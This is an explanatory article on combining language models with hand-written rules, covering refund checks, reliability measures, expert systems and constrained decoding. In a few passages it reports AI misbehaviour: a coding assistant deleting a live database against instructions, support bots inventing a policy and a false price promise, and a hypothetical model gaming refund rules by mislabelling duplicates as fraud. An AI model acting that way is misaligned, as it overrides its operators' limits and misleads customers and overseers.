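# Language models combined with hand-written rules: how reliable the whole can be, and whether the rules limit it

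## What these hybrid systems are

A hybrid system is software in which a large language model and hand-written rules both affect the result. A large language model (from here on, "the model") is a neural network trained on text to produce text, and its answer to the same request can vary. Rules are conditions and actions that people write out and ordinary software executes the same way each time. Companies use hybrid systems to answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork, sort software incidents and move money.

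### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "I was charged twice, can you sort it out?" Payment software can't act on that message because it doesn't give the details in a form the software can use. Stripe's *Create a refund* says that the payment company's refund function accepts an exact charge identifier, a whole-number amount in the smallest currency unit (cents, for dollars) and, optionally, one of three reasons: duplicate, fraudulent or requested by the customer.

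The model reads the customer's message, looks up their recent payments and finds two charges of $49 a few seconds apart. Before any money moves, it writes a structured request to refund one of the charges, giving the amount as 4900 cents and the reason as "duplicate".

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product that sits between a model and the tools it can call, and applies rules to the model's requests. The product's tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, has a single rule that permits a refund when the amount is under $1,000, so a request for $500 goes through and a request for $2,000 does not. The customer's wording cannot change the limit itself, because the check runs outside the program that contains the model.

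Stripe's refund function then sends the money back to the card that paid. It returns an error if the identifier is invalid, the shop has already refunded the whole charge, or the amount exceeds what is left of the charge. This last stage is conventional automation that follows explicit rules throughout, and it would run identically if a clerk had filled in the fields. Without a model, the shop would need that clerk, or a web form with a "duplicate charge" option, which would leave the customer to translate the request into the form's options.

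Writing "never refund more than $1,000" into the model's instructions does not create a rule in this sense, because the model has to apply the limit itself and may fail to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. AWS says in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that a model may misinterpret business rules or exceed its authority, and gives this as the reason for keeping the check outside the model.

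Tight control over the model seems to be normal practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. They found that 68% of the deployed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. Organisations were deliberately giving up capability for control. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data come from April to November 2025, so the percentages may have changed since.

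### How each part fails

A faulty rule fails the same way every time. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* (Cedar is a language for writing such rules) says refunds should be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts *less than* 500. It will therefore reject every refund of exactly $500 until someone edits one character. Mismatched units can cause the same kind of error. The AWS tutorial counts in dollars and Stripe in cents, so a shop that combined them without converting would compare 4900 cents with a limit of 1,000 dollars as plain numbers and refuse every $49 refund.

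Rules also fail in cases their writers did not foresee. How they fail depends on what the system does when no rule applies. Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits, so it also refuses legitimate requests that nobody wrote a rule for. An unforeseen harmful request can still pass if it meets a rule's conditions. Suppose the customer bought two tickets at $49 each, and the model mistakes the second payment for a duplicate and tries to refund it. The refund passes every check because the amount is under the limit, the charge exists and nobody has refunded it, so the shop loses $49.

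*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple models with rules, sorts the failures of a model's reply into six kinds. Rules can identify five of them, such as a reply in the wrong format or a forbidden action. The sixth is a "plausible but wrong" reply, which looks exactly like a right one, and catching it takes a second reader, a person or some independent evidence.

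The language model has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can handle "you lot billed me double" or a message half in Spanish without anyone having planned for either, but its errors are unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Models that solved a task once often failed it on another run. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although they coped well with technical faults such as a tool that did not respond. In the simulated customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models committed far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare.

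Their consistency score helps compare the two parts. If a system succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Success every time gives 1, success half the time gives 0, and success in four runs out of five gives only 0.36. Failure every time also gives 1, so the faulty $500 rule would get the top score. Consistency is very useful because it makes an error easy to find and to fix once, but it is not evidence that the behaviour is right.

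A model's errors can also be persuasive. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that a support reply signed "Sam" described this as expected behaviour under a new login policy, but Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (齐, 2026), a *People's Daily* article on false promises by AI customer service, describes a complaint against a used-car platform in Beijing. According to the buyer, the platform's assistant had said that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer fee. After the buyer paid a deposit, sales staff asked for another 1,000 yuan. In both cases the damage came from what the customer was told. A limit on refund amounts doesn't check what the model tells customers, so a shop can guard its payments well and still let the model promise a refund that the rules will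 block.

The model and the rules fail on different cases, so together they can catch more errors than either alone. Handschuh and colleagues report results for an invoice-payment system from a programming contest. It used a small model with 8 billion parameters and was tested on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, and the code checks alone paid 89. When either could stop a payment, the system paid none of them, but it also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

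The zero overstates how reliable the design is. On another set of 600, which the builders ran blind before they added some of the checks, the figures were 337, 174 and 29. The 29 that slipped past both the model and the checks are still fewer than the 98 or so expected if the two had made their mistakes independently. Part of the difference may come from a rule that holds the payment when the model's reply is missing or unreadable.

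### Six measures

Reliability is the probability that the system does the right thing on a request drawn from its real use. This definition follows the American software engineering standard, which defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) quotes that standard and adapts it to language models. The environment determines the mix of requests, which engineers call the operational profile. If each type of request has a share *w* of the mix and a success rate *r*, the reliability on a single request is the sum of *w* × *r* over all types.

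Suppose nine in ten messages concern plain double charges, which the refund system handles correctly 98% of the time, and one in ten concern partial refunds, which it handles correctly 60% of the time. Its reliability is about 94%. If a sale raises the share of partial refunds to half, reliability drops to 79%, even though the model and the rules are unchanged. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore differs from reliability, which depends on the current mix of requests. Small failure rates also add up. A system that is right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of handling 100 independent requests without a mistake.

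Reliability also differs from safety, which concerns how much harm a failure does. A refund system that refuses every request never pays out wrongly, but it is useless. How much reliability is enough depends on whether a person oversees the system. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

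An example with numbers makes the remaining terms easier to tell apart. Suppose 1,000 refund messages arrive. The rules and the payment software provide a correct action for 900 of them; the other 100 need something the software cannot do, such as paying a different card. The system delivers 800 results, 760 of them correct, and withholds the other 200, including all 100 it could not resolve.

- *Coverage* is the share of real requests for which the rules provide a correct action: here 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
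- *Yield* is the share of all requests that end in a correct, delivered result: 760 of 1,000, or 76%. Withheld answers count against it.
- *Precision* is the share of delivered results that are correct: 760 of 800, or 95%. Withheld answers do not count.
- A *reliability floor* is the level of correct or safe behaviour that the rules secure however badly the model does: no single refund of $1,000 or more goes out, even if the model requests one for every message.
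- A *cap* is the level of performance that the system cannot pass however good the model becomes, because of the rules: with no other way to act, the yield here can never exceed 90%.

The same system can have a precision of 95% and a yield of 76%, so a seller may advertise the first figure while a critic complains of the second. If the operator withholds another 100 doubtful results, 70 of them correct, precision rises to 98.6% but yield falls to 69%. The original system's reliability is 86% if the operator counts passing the 100 unresolvable messages to a clerk as the right thing to do, which it arguably is.

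### A floor and a cap are different claims

If a hybrid system can do no better than its rules, then the rules cap its performance. Evidence that the rules prevent disasters shows that they set a floor, but it neither supports nor refutes the claim that they set a cap. A system can have a cap, a floor, both or neither, as variations on the refund case show.

*Both.* The $1,000 limit, with no way round it, stops every large mistaken refund and also every large refund that a customer is owed.

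Some rules guarantee a minimum level of reliability without limiting how well the system can perform. Stripe's refund function, for example, rejects any refund larger than the amount left on the charge. No correct refund exceeds that amount, so the check blocks only wrong actions.

A rule can block correct results without preventing wrong ones. Suppose a shop drops the dollar limit on refunds but still gives the model only one action, a full refund to the original card. A customer who is owed half the price cannot get the right refund, and the model can still refund any purchase it misreads.

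*Neither.* The model can use every tool a human clerk has, and the only rule writes each action to a log after the event.

A rule also guarantees only the property it tests. The tutorial's rule checks each request separately, so twenty refunds of $900 would all pass. Stopping them requires a different rule, such as one AWS supports that keeps the running total within a session under a budget. The guarantee depends on every payment request going through the check, so the limit guarantees very little if the model's program has a second key to the payment account.

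### Five ways to couple rules to a model

Handschuh and colleagues distinguish thirteen patterns. Five broader ones are enough to examine what the rules guarantee and how they limit the system. One product may well use several of the five. The refund system above uses commands and a check.

- Rules can receive the model's commands: the model turns "I was charged twice" into a charge identifier, an amount and a reason, and ordinary software executes them.
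- Rules can check the model's proposals: a checker, meaning a rule-based test that accepts or refuses what the model proposes, compares the refund with the limit before any money moves.
- Rules can make the decision: the model only extracts the facts, such as the two payment times and amounts, and the rules work out whether the customer gets a refund.
- Rules can fix the order of steps: a script confirms the customer's identity, then finds the charge, then offers the refund, and calls on the model only to phrase a question or interpret an answer.
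- Rules can take over when the model fails: if the model times out or a monitor reports trouble, a fallback, meaning a simpler component, handles the request, an arrangement related to designs that pair a fast component with a slow one and borrow the psychologists' names System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking).

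## The argument that a hybrid system is only as good as its rules

The claim that a hybrid system is only as good as its rules has no standard statement, but all of its parts have been published. Together they form an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Software that acts on the world accepts only exact commands.
2. A model's output is loose, so hand-written rules have to define which commands exist and turn the output into one of them.
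3. Hand-written rules cover only part of what people ask for.
4. So the system succeeds only where its rules do, however good the model is.

Stripe's refund function, which takes a charge identifier and a whole number of cents, is an ordinary example of premise 1. Coyote Tracks' *Just slap an LLM on the front end*, a blog post on Apple's AI features, argues that being "less wrong" is not enough when a task requires exactness, because the end result is correct only if every step is.

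Premise 2 describes a common design. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which a neural network turns text or images into symbols, meaning explicit items of data, and a program works out the answer from those. The traditional version assumes that experts in the field supply the program. An article in ACM Queue criticises designs in which a model may only call functions from a fixed list, because the inability to generalise over those calls makes the whole system less flexible.

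*Unbundling AI* (Evans, 2023) states the conclusion most clearly, in discussing the voice assistants of the 2010s. People could ask these assistants anything, but the assistants could answer only 10, 20 or 50 things, each built by hand. Evans does not extend this to language models, which can in theory produce the answer as well as understand the question. The difficulty then becomes whether the answer is right. So the published argument concerns systems that can give only hand-built answers.

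### Expert systems and the cost of coverage

The best evidence for premise 3, that rules cover only part of what people ask, comes from expert systems. These programs, prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, applied a specialist's knowledge, often written as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. According to McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), when used as intended it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

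Outside that use it did badly. If a doctor entered a bacterium that the program did not cover, it replied "unrecognized response". If a doctor entered cholera, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before then. The first failure lowers only yield, while the second also lowers precision. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended and usually did not detect their own limits.

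In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named a second obstacle, the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", meaning that getting knowledge into a program took too much human labour. Their remedy was to spend a decade writing down common-sense knowledge that programs could use when their specialist rules didn't cover a case. Lenat continued this work for about forty years without reaching the general intelligence he sought.

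The fullest record of how many rules a system needs to cover its task concerns XCON, first called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their own components, so most computers it sold were one of a kind. XCON added any parts missing from an order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes its development. The first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

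The experts could not simply list what was missing, but they noticed a gap when they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they wrongly insisted that they had already explained everything.

DEC then tested the program on 50 recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company put it to work, expecting it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. But 50 orders had been far too small a sample of what customers might ask for, and from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorts the reports into five classes of roughly equal size: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, bad input and confusion among the staff. That would mean wrong or missing rules caused problems in something like 16% of orders.

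Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that XCON eventually configured over 97% of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers. This took more than 50 person-years of work, during which the program grew to about 3,500 rules. Roughly half of the added rules refined what it already did, and the other half extended it to new computers and new tasks, such as laying out cables.

The rules had to be updated as the products changed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year, or around 60 a week. The jump from 3,500 in a single year suggests that the lower figure was already old, or that the two counts used different methods. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a similar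 program at AT&T, write in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that some of AT&T's own products changed nearly as fast as DEC's.

Even so, Bobrow and colleagues judged the upkeep "very worthwhile", given the savings. XCON therefore counts against a strong reading of premise 3. Rules can cover nearly all of a narrow field if someone pays to write and maintain them. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same for everything a customer might type into a chat window. The upkeep problem has also returned with language models. *The Fatal Flaw in Rules-Based Smart Software* (2024) likens the hand-written rules that stopped ChatGPT at certain people's names to those of AskJeeves, a 1990s search service whose rules needed constant adjustment.

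### The chain formula

MYCIN accepted only single words and standard phrases, so its users had to translate what they meant into those terms. A language model can do this for them, and a short calculation shows how much that helps.

A request succeeds if the rules provide a correct action for it, the model translates it into the right command, and the software executes that command correctly. Let *c* be coverage, *t* the share of covered requests that the model translates correctly, and *r* the share of correct commands that the software executes correctly. Then

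success = *c* × *t* × *r*

Success here means yield. Suppose coverage is 80%, the model translates 95% of covered requests correctly, and the software executes 98% of correct commands correctly. For comparison, suppose that without a model only 70% of users would use the exact phrasing the rules expect.

| System | *c* | *t* | *r* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.549 |
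| Hybrid | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.745 |
| Hybrid with a perfect model | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.784 |
| Hybrid with more rules | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.838 |

The hybrid beats the rules alone by almost 20 percentage points, so the model's ability is not wasted. But a perfect model would add only 4 more points, while raising the rules' coverage to 90% would add 9. Out of 1,000 requests, the hybrid fails on about 255: 200 because no rule provides a correct action, 40 because the model mistranslates the request, and about 15 because the software fails.

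A better model raises the success rate more when a request takes several commands. Suppose each request needs three, each with the same chances of correct translation and execution as before, and the rules provide all three for 80% of requests. The success rate falls to 0.80 × (0.95 × 0.98)³, or 0.646. A perfect model would raise it to 0.753, a gain of nearly 11 points instead of 4, though the rules still cap it at 0.80.

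### When the parts are not independent

The multiplication is exact because *t* is measured only on covered requests and *r* only on correctly translated ones. Someone who tests the parts separately may well measure something else, such as the model's accuracy on all requests.

Suppose the 95% is a figure of that kind, so that the model misreads 50 requests in 1,000. If all 50 are requests that the rules don't cover anyway, the misreadings don't lower the success rate, which is 0.784. That could happen if unusual requests are hard for both rule-writers and models. If all 50 are among the 800 covered requests, the success rate drops to 0.735. Dependence between the parts can change the success rate by a few points in either direction, but can't raise it above 0.80.

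The one exception is when the model gets the facts wrong and the system reaches the right result anyway. Stein and colleagues found that this happens often in some systems. They compared two ways of supplying a program with symbols. In one, they trained a neural network together with the program and corrected the network only on the final answer. In the other, a general model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash read the input with no special training.

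In CLUTRR, one of their five tasks, the system must work out how two people in a short text are related. In one example, the general model extracted the right family facts, but the program could not deduce the answer from them. The trained network supplied a false fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program then gave the right answer. Among the cases where the trained system was right and the system using the general model was wrong, the trained network had the correct symbols in none on CLUTRR, 14% on a task about pictures of simple objects, and 16% on one about identifying leaves.

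The leaf task shows how a program can limit a more capable model. The program, a decision tree from a forestry database, identifies a plant from its leaf's edge, shape and texture. Larger general models narrowed the trained system's lead, but the best still trailed by 31 percentage points. Many of their errors came from features that are very hard to make out in a photograph. Most people the researchers asked disagreed with the trained network's readings of edge and shape, even though those readings led to the right plant.

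The formula therefore needs an extra term for cases where a wrong translation still leads to a correct result. If the rules are faulty, a model that translates more accurately can score lower.

Relying on such lucky errors would do most businesses more harm than good, because it makes their records false. Suppose a shop's rules wrongly refuse refunds for some duplicate charges but refund any charge marked as fraudulent. A model trained only on whether customers got the right amount could learn to mark those duplicates as fraud. Its success rate could then exceed the cap, but the shop's fraud figures would be too inaccurate to use.

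### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument holds when the model describes each request truthfully and every result has to pass through a finite set of actions that rules define, as in the shop that can only refund in full. How much this matters depends on coverage. tianpan.co's *The Hybrid Automation Stack* (2026), a practitioner's guide, suggests asking whether rules can specify each task completely or whether it needs judgement. When rules can specify a task completely, *c* is close to 1 and the cap has little effect.

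Premise 3 fails when the available actions are general. A model that can write and run Python code still has to produce exact commands, and the software that runs them is still a finite set of hand-written rules, but those rules can be combined to carry out practically any calculation, including ones nobody planned for. Belle points out in *Beyond Large Language Models* that such a model doesn't have to guess at mathematical relationships, since it can calculate and check the output. The ACM Queue article makes a similar point about a list of fixed functions, which grows into a full programming language once the model can store results under names and reuse them.

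Success then depends more on the model, because writing a correct program is harder than choosing from a menu. Suppose general actions raise coverage to 98% but the model gets only 80% of its programs right. Success is 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.768, barely better than the original hybrid. If the model improves to 95%, success rises to 0.912, far above the old cap. However, a program can act only on what the computer can reach. If the payment company's software sends refunds only to the original card, no program the model writes can send a refund to a different card.

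A model can also write the rules in advance. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, recommends considering this where the finished system doesn't need to understand free text, because people can inspect and test the code before relying on it. This weakens premise 3 by making rules easier to produce, though XCON's history suggests that typing them in was never the main effort, and someone still has to find out what the rules should be. Stein and colleagues, judging by models available in early 2025, said the significant remaining frontier was inferring the symbols and the program automatically. Stanford CodeX's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs* also treats whether hybrid systems need hand-built structures for each new field as an open question.

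Premise 2 fails when the rules only check results that the model proposes, because the rules then do not have to contain those results. A proof checker, for example, can accept a valid proof that nobody had thought of. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases and the check wrongly rejects a share *f* of right results, the yield is *a* × (1 − *f*). With *a* at 90% and *f* at 2%, the yield is about 88%, and a perfect model would raise it to 98%. The rules therefore cap the yield only to the extent that they reject right results.

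Checks can also raise the success rate if the model gets a chance to correct itself. Winikoff examined 50 recorded runs of the model Qwen3 on a simulated airline help desk. The model failed seven, three of them by misapplying the airline's written policy. In one of those three, it judged a booking to be less than 24 hours old because it compared the dates and ignored the times. A simple rule would have got this right. But the model could still act only through the tools provided, so missing tools can limit a system even where its checks do not.

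The argument also fails if the system can handle requests that its rules don't cover in another way. Suppose the hybrid with 80% coverage passes the other 20% of requests to a model that can answer freely and is right 60% of the time. Success rises from 0.745 to 0.865. This works only if the system can tell which requests its rules don't cover, and MYCIN's answer on cholera shows that a system may fail to do so.

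## Turning the model's text into commands that software accepts

In the chain formula, *t* is the share of covered requests that the model translates correctly. It depends on the model, but also on how the software prompts the model for a command and handles the reply. Smart homes make this easy to examine because their commands are short, mistakes such as turning off the wrong light are easy to see, and in 2025 Amazon and Google both began using language models to control devices that people already owned.

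### From a sentence to a command

*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) uses an example home with a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. When someone says "dim the balcony light to 50%", a typical system takes five steps.

1. The software draws up a list of permitted commands from the home's device registry, a record of which devices exist and what each can do. The balcony light can turn on, turn off and change brightness.
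2. A schema, meaning a formal description of a valid command, sets out the fields. Changing the brightness needs a whole number from 0 to 100.
3. The model reads the request, the list and the schema, and generates a command: balcony light, set brightness, 50.
4. Ordinary software validates the command. It checks that the text has the right form, that the device and the operation exist, and that the number is in range.
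5. The software sends the command to the light, which dims.

Masood and colleagues gave requests like this to three small versions of the model Qwen2.5, and several went wrong at step 3. Asked to set the balcony light to 150%, the smallest model wrote 150. The middle-sized one wrote 120 and put a colon where a full stop belonged. The largest wrote 100, which made a valid command but not the one requested. Asked to turn on an air conditioner in the bedroom, which has none, the largest model referred to one that didn't exist, and the other two turned up the thermostat in the living room.

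Validation would stop the 150, the misplaced colon and the invented air conditioner, but not the brightness of 100 or either thermostat setting. It also wouldn't catch the mistake all three models made with "turn off the light". The home has two lights and the person didn't specify which one, so the models should have refused or asked, but they all switched off the one in the living room.

### What a schema catches and what it misses

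A schema rules out malformed output and, if it is detailed enough, commands that don't exist, but it can't rule out a well-formed command that is wrong, such as one for the wrong lamp.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested how often output that fits the required schema is also correct, using 300 restaurant orders and a seven-item menu. JSON is a text format of named fields that most software can read. The strongest of the four models, GPT-OSS 120B, produced JSON that fitted the schema every time, whether or not the provider enforced it. But only 81.3% of its orders were exactly right with enforcement and 83.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring was strict enough to count a missing default size as an error, and with enforcement this model never accepted an order that it should have refused. With enforcement, the weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, also fitted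 the schema every time, but it got only 2% of the orders right and accepted an unsafe or impossible order in 41.7% of cases.

Two errors in Li's test show which mistakes a schema can block. Qwen3-30B accepted a burger with pineapple, although the menu offered no such extra. A more detailed schema, listing the extras for each dish, would have blocked that order. The same model turned "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado. No schema could reasonably block that order, because another customer might want avocado in both bowls.

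Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found much the same with calls to software functions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema did not change their accuracy of about 55%. With Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma also tested requests that none of the available functions suited. Mistral-7B called a function anyway more than half the time, so a list of permitted commands arguably needs an option to do nothing.

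In the system that Masood and colleagues built, also called Trail, a small model picks a room, then a device in that room, then an operation. At each step it can give some of its probability to "none of these". The software multiplies the probabilities of the three picks and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27. Picks with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 60% give 0.25, so the system refuses even though each pick was more likely than not. Ordinary code handles any arithmetic, such as reading the current temperature and subtracting 2 for "2 degrees cooler".

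The researchers compared this with a model of the same size that they had trained to write whole commands. On homes and phrasing similar to the training data, Trail did slightly worse, scoring 86.2% against 89.7%. When they changed the homes, the device descriptions or the available operations, Trail scored 85.3% and the other model fell to 69.8%. The gap was widest when the system lacked the information it needed and should have refused, where Trail scored 88.5% and the other model 24.5%. Trail did worse than the other model on requests that stated only a goal, at 70.3% against 77.1%. A language model generated most of the rewordings and changed homes, so results in real households may differ.

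Trail's software reads its list of commands from the registry each time, so a new lamp becomes available without anyone writing a rule for it. This also weakens the premise that people must write every command by hand, though the software still can't do anything that no device supports.

Some developers cannot copy the refusal rule because it requires the model's probabilities. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that OpenAI no longer supplies these probabilities for its GPT-5 models and that Anthropic has never supplied them.

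### Blocking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output while the model is still writing, rather than checking for it afterward as validation does. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result under a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed text. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%. The output will be well formed unless it hits a length limit.

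*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o got 95.7% of school maths problems right, but none of its replies was valid JSON because it wrapped each one in formatting marks. Constrained decoding solves this problem by letting the model produce only text that fits the required format. How much it slows the model depends on the software. Replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding in that test, but Verma measured only 1.05 to 1.27 times as long on a recent system.

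Blocking tokens can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose the format allows only a single word, "yes" or "no". Without blocking, the model starts with "yes" 70% of the time, but only 1% of those answers end there. The rest continue, perhaps as "yes, but only on weekdays", which the format forbids. The model starts with "no" the other 30% of the time, and 90% of those answers end there.

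| Answer | Model starts with it | Then stops | Valid replies, as share of all | Share of valid replies | Share with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 70% |
| no | 30% | 90% | 27% | 97.5% | 30% |

Blocking raises the share of "yes" among the model's valid replies from 2.5% (0.7 out of 27.7) to 70%. Both words are permitted first tokens, so the software leaves the 70–30 split between them unchanged. It blocks every continuation only after the first token is chosen, when the model can no longer change a "yes". A system that always picks the most likely token would answer "yes" every time.

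*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula. Let α be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at a given step. Blocking the other tokens divides the probability of a valid answer by the product of the α's at each step of that answer. Dividing by 0.01 makes "yes" 100 times as likely, while dividing by 0.9 makes "no" only about 1.1 times as likely. Because these factors differ, blocking distorts the relative probabilities of the two answers.

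Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, measured a real case. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs a function that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, is `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21%, is the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gives `matrix_power`, which does something else, a probability of 0.20%. If software blocks invalid names, the model can still write "matrix", because other valid names begin that way. The software then blocks "rank", and the model writes `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time. That function exists but gives the wrong result, which is probably worse for the programmer than an error message.

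In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues nevertheless prove that blocking can't make the right answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The yes/no example is consistent with this. If the right answer is "no", the model gives it in valid form 27% of the time when writing freely and 30% with blocking. But in the proof, every badly formed reply counts as a failure. A system that instead discarded those replies and retried until one was valid would get "no" 97.5% of the time, after 3.6 attempts on average. Blocking can therefore produce far more wrong answers than retrying, even though it does better than a single free attempt.

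Retrying gets expensive when valid replies are rare, and there are cheaper remedies:

- AdapTrack goes back and chooses a different beginning when most of the model's probability turns out to lie on blocked tokens. On real code it produced up to 38.93% more correct completions than plain blocking.
- Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small add-on that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending, and adjust the probabilities accordingly. This removed most of the distortion and took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking alone.
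- *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself to suit the grammar, which improved its constrained output by 9.8 points on average over three tasks.

A designer can also change the format. If a model rarely stops after "yes", the list of answers is probably missing one, such as "it depends".

### What a required format does to accuracy

Measurements from 2026 range from no loss to a loss of more than 40 percentage points. Most of the spread seems to come from how capable the model is, how hard the task is and whether the format leaves the model room to reason.

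*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on maths, science and logic questions in four formats. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when they were only asked for a format. The one large exception came with blocking, when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in the XML format and its maths score fell by 59 points. In the answer field, it wrote things like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

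The results in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) depended on the model, the format and the length limit, so they contradict this less than they first seem to. Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard maths problems when it had to answer in a demanding JSON format, with fields for the known values, the approach and a verified series of steps. Nearly half of the replies hit the length limit. With four times the limit, Haiku scored 84.0%, and with a simple format that had one field for reasoning it lost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coped with the demanding format even under the original limit. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with that format, but none of its replies hit the limit, so length can't explain the drop.

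Verma attributes the loss to blocking tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues attribute it to asking for JSON. In Verma's tests on school maths, asking for JSON changed scores by a few points in either direction, and two of the three models improved. Blocking tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Problem difficulty may partly explain the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and on the harder maths problems that Lee and colleagues used, asking for JSON lowered its score by about 9 points. Only Verma tested Llama-3.1-8B, so its large drop may just reflect an unusual sensitivity to blocking.

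*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the largest loss on a task that resembles real commands. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries fitted the schema with or without blocking, but blocking lowered the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures with blocking, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

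| Study and task | Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, hard maths | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | demanding JSON instead of free text | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Fan, hard maths | Claude Haiku 4.5 | demanding JSON instead of free text | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan, hard maths | GPT-4o-mini | demanding JSON instead of free text | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Verma, school maths | Qwen3-8B | blocking added to a request for JSON | 95.1% | 93.9% |
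| Verma, school maths | Llama-3.1-8B | blocking added to a request for JSON | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Ray, calendar entries | Qwen2.5-1.5B | blocking added to a request for JSON | 91.5% | 48.0% |

Other studies find that restricting the model's output does no harm, or helps. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same, blocking invalid text worked as well as or better than letting the model write freely, and ruling out impossible answers improved results by up to 17.4%. They argue that earlier studies often compared different prompts. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. For program code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that rules that fit the target language help small models more than large ones.

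The best-supported remedy is to let the model reason freely and then put its answer into the required format. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues compared it with answering directly in the format across 72 combinations of model, task and format. It helped significantly in 42 and hurt in 2, but it takes two calls to the model instead of one. Letting the model think before its formatted reply helped in 43 and hurt in 11.

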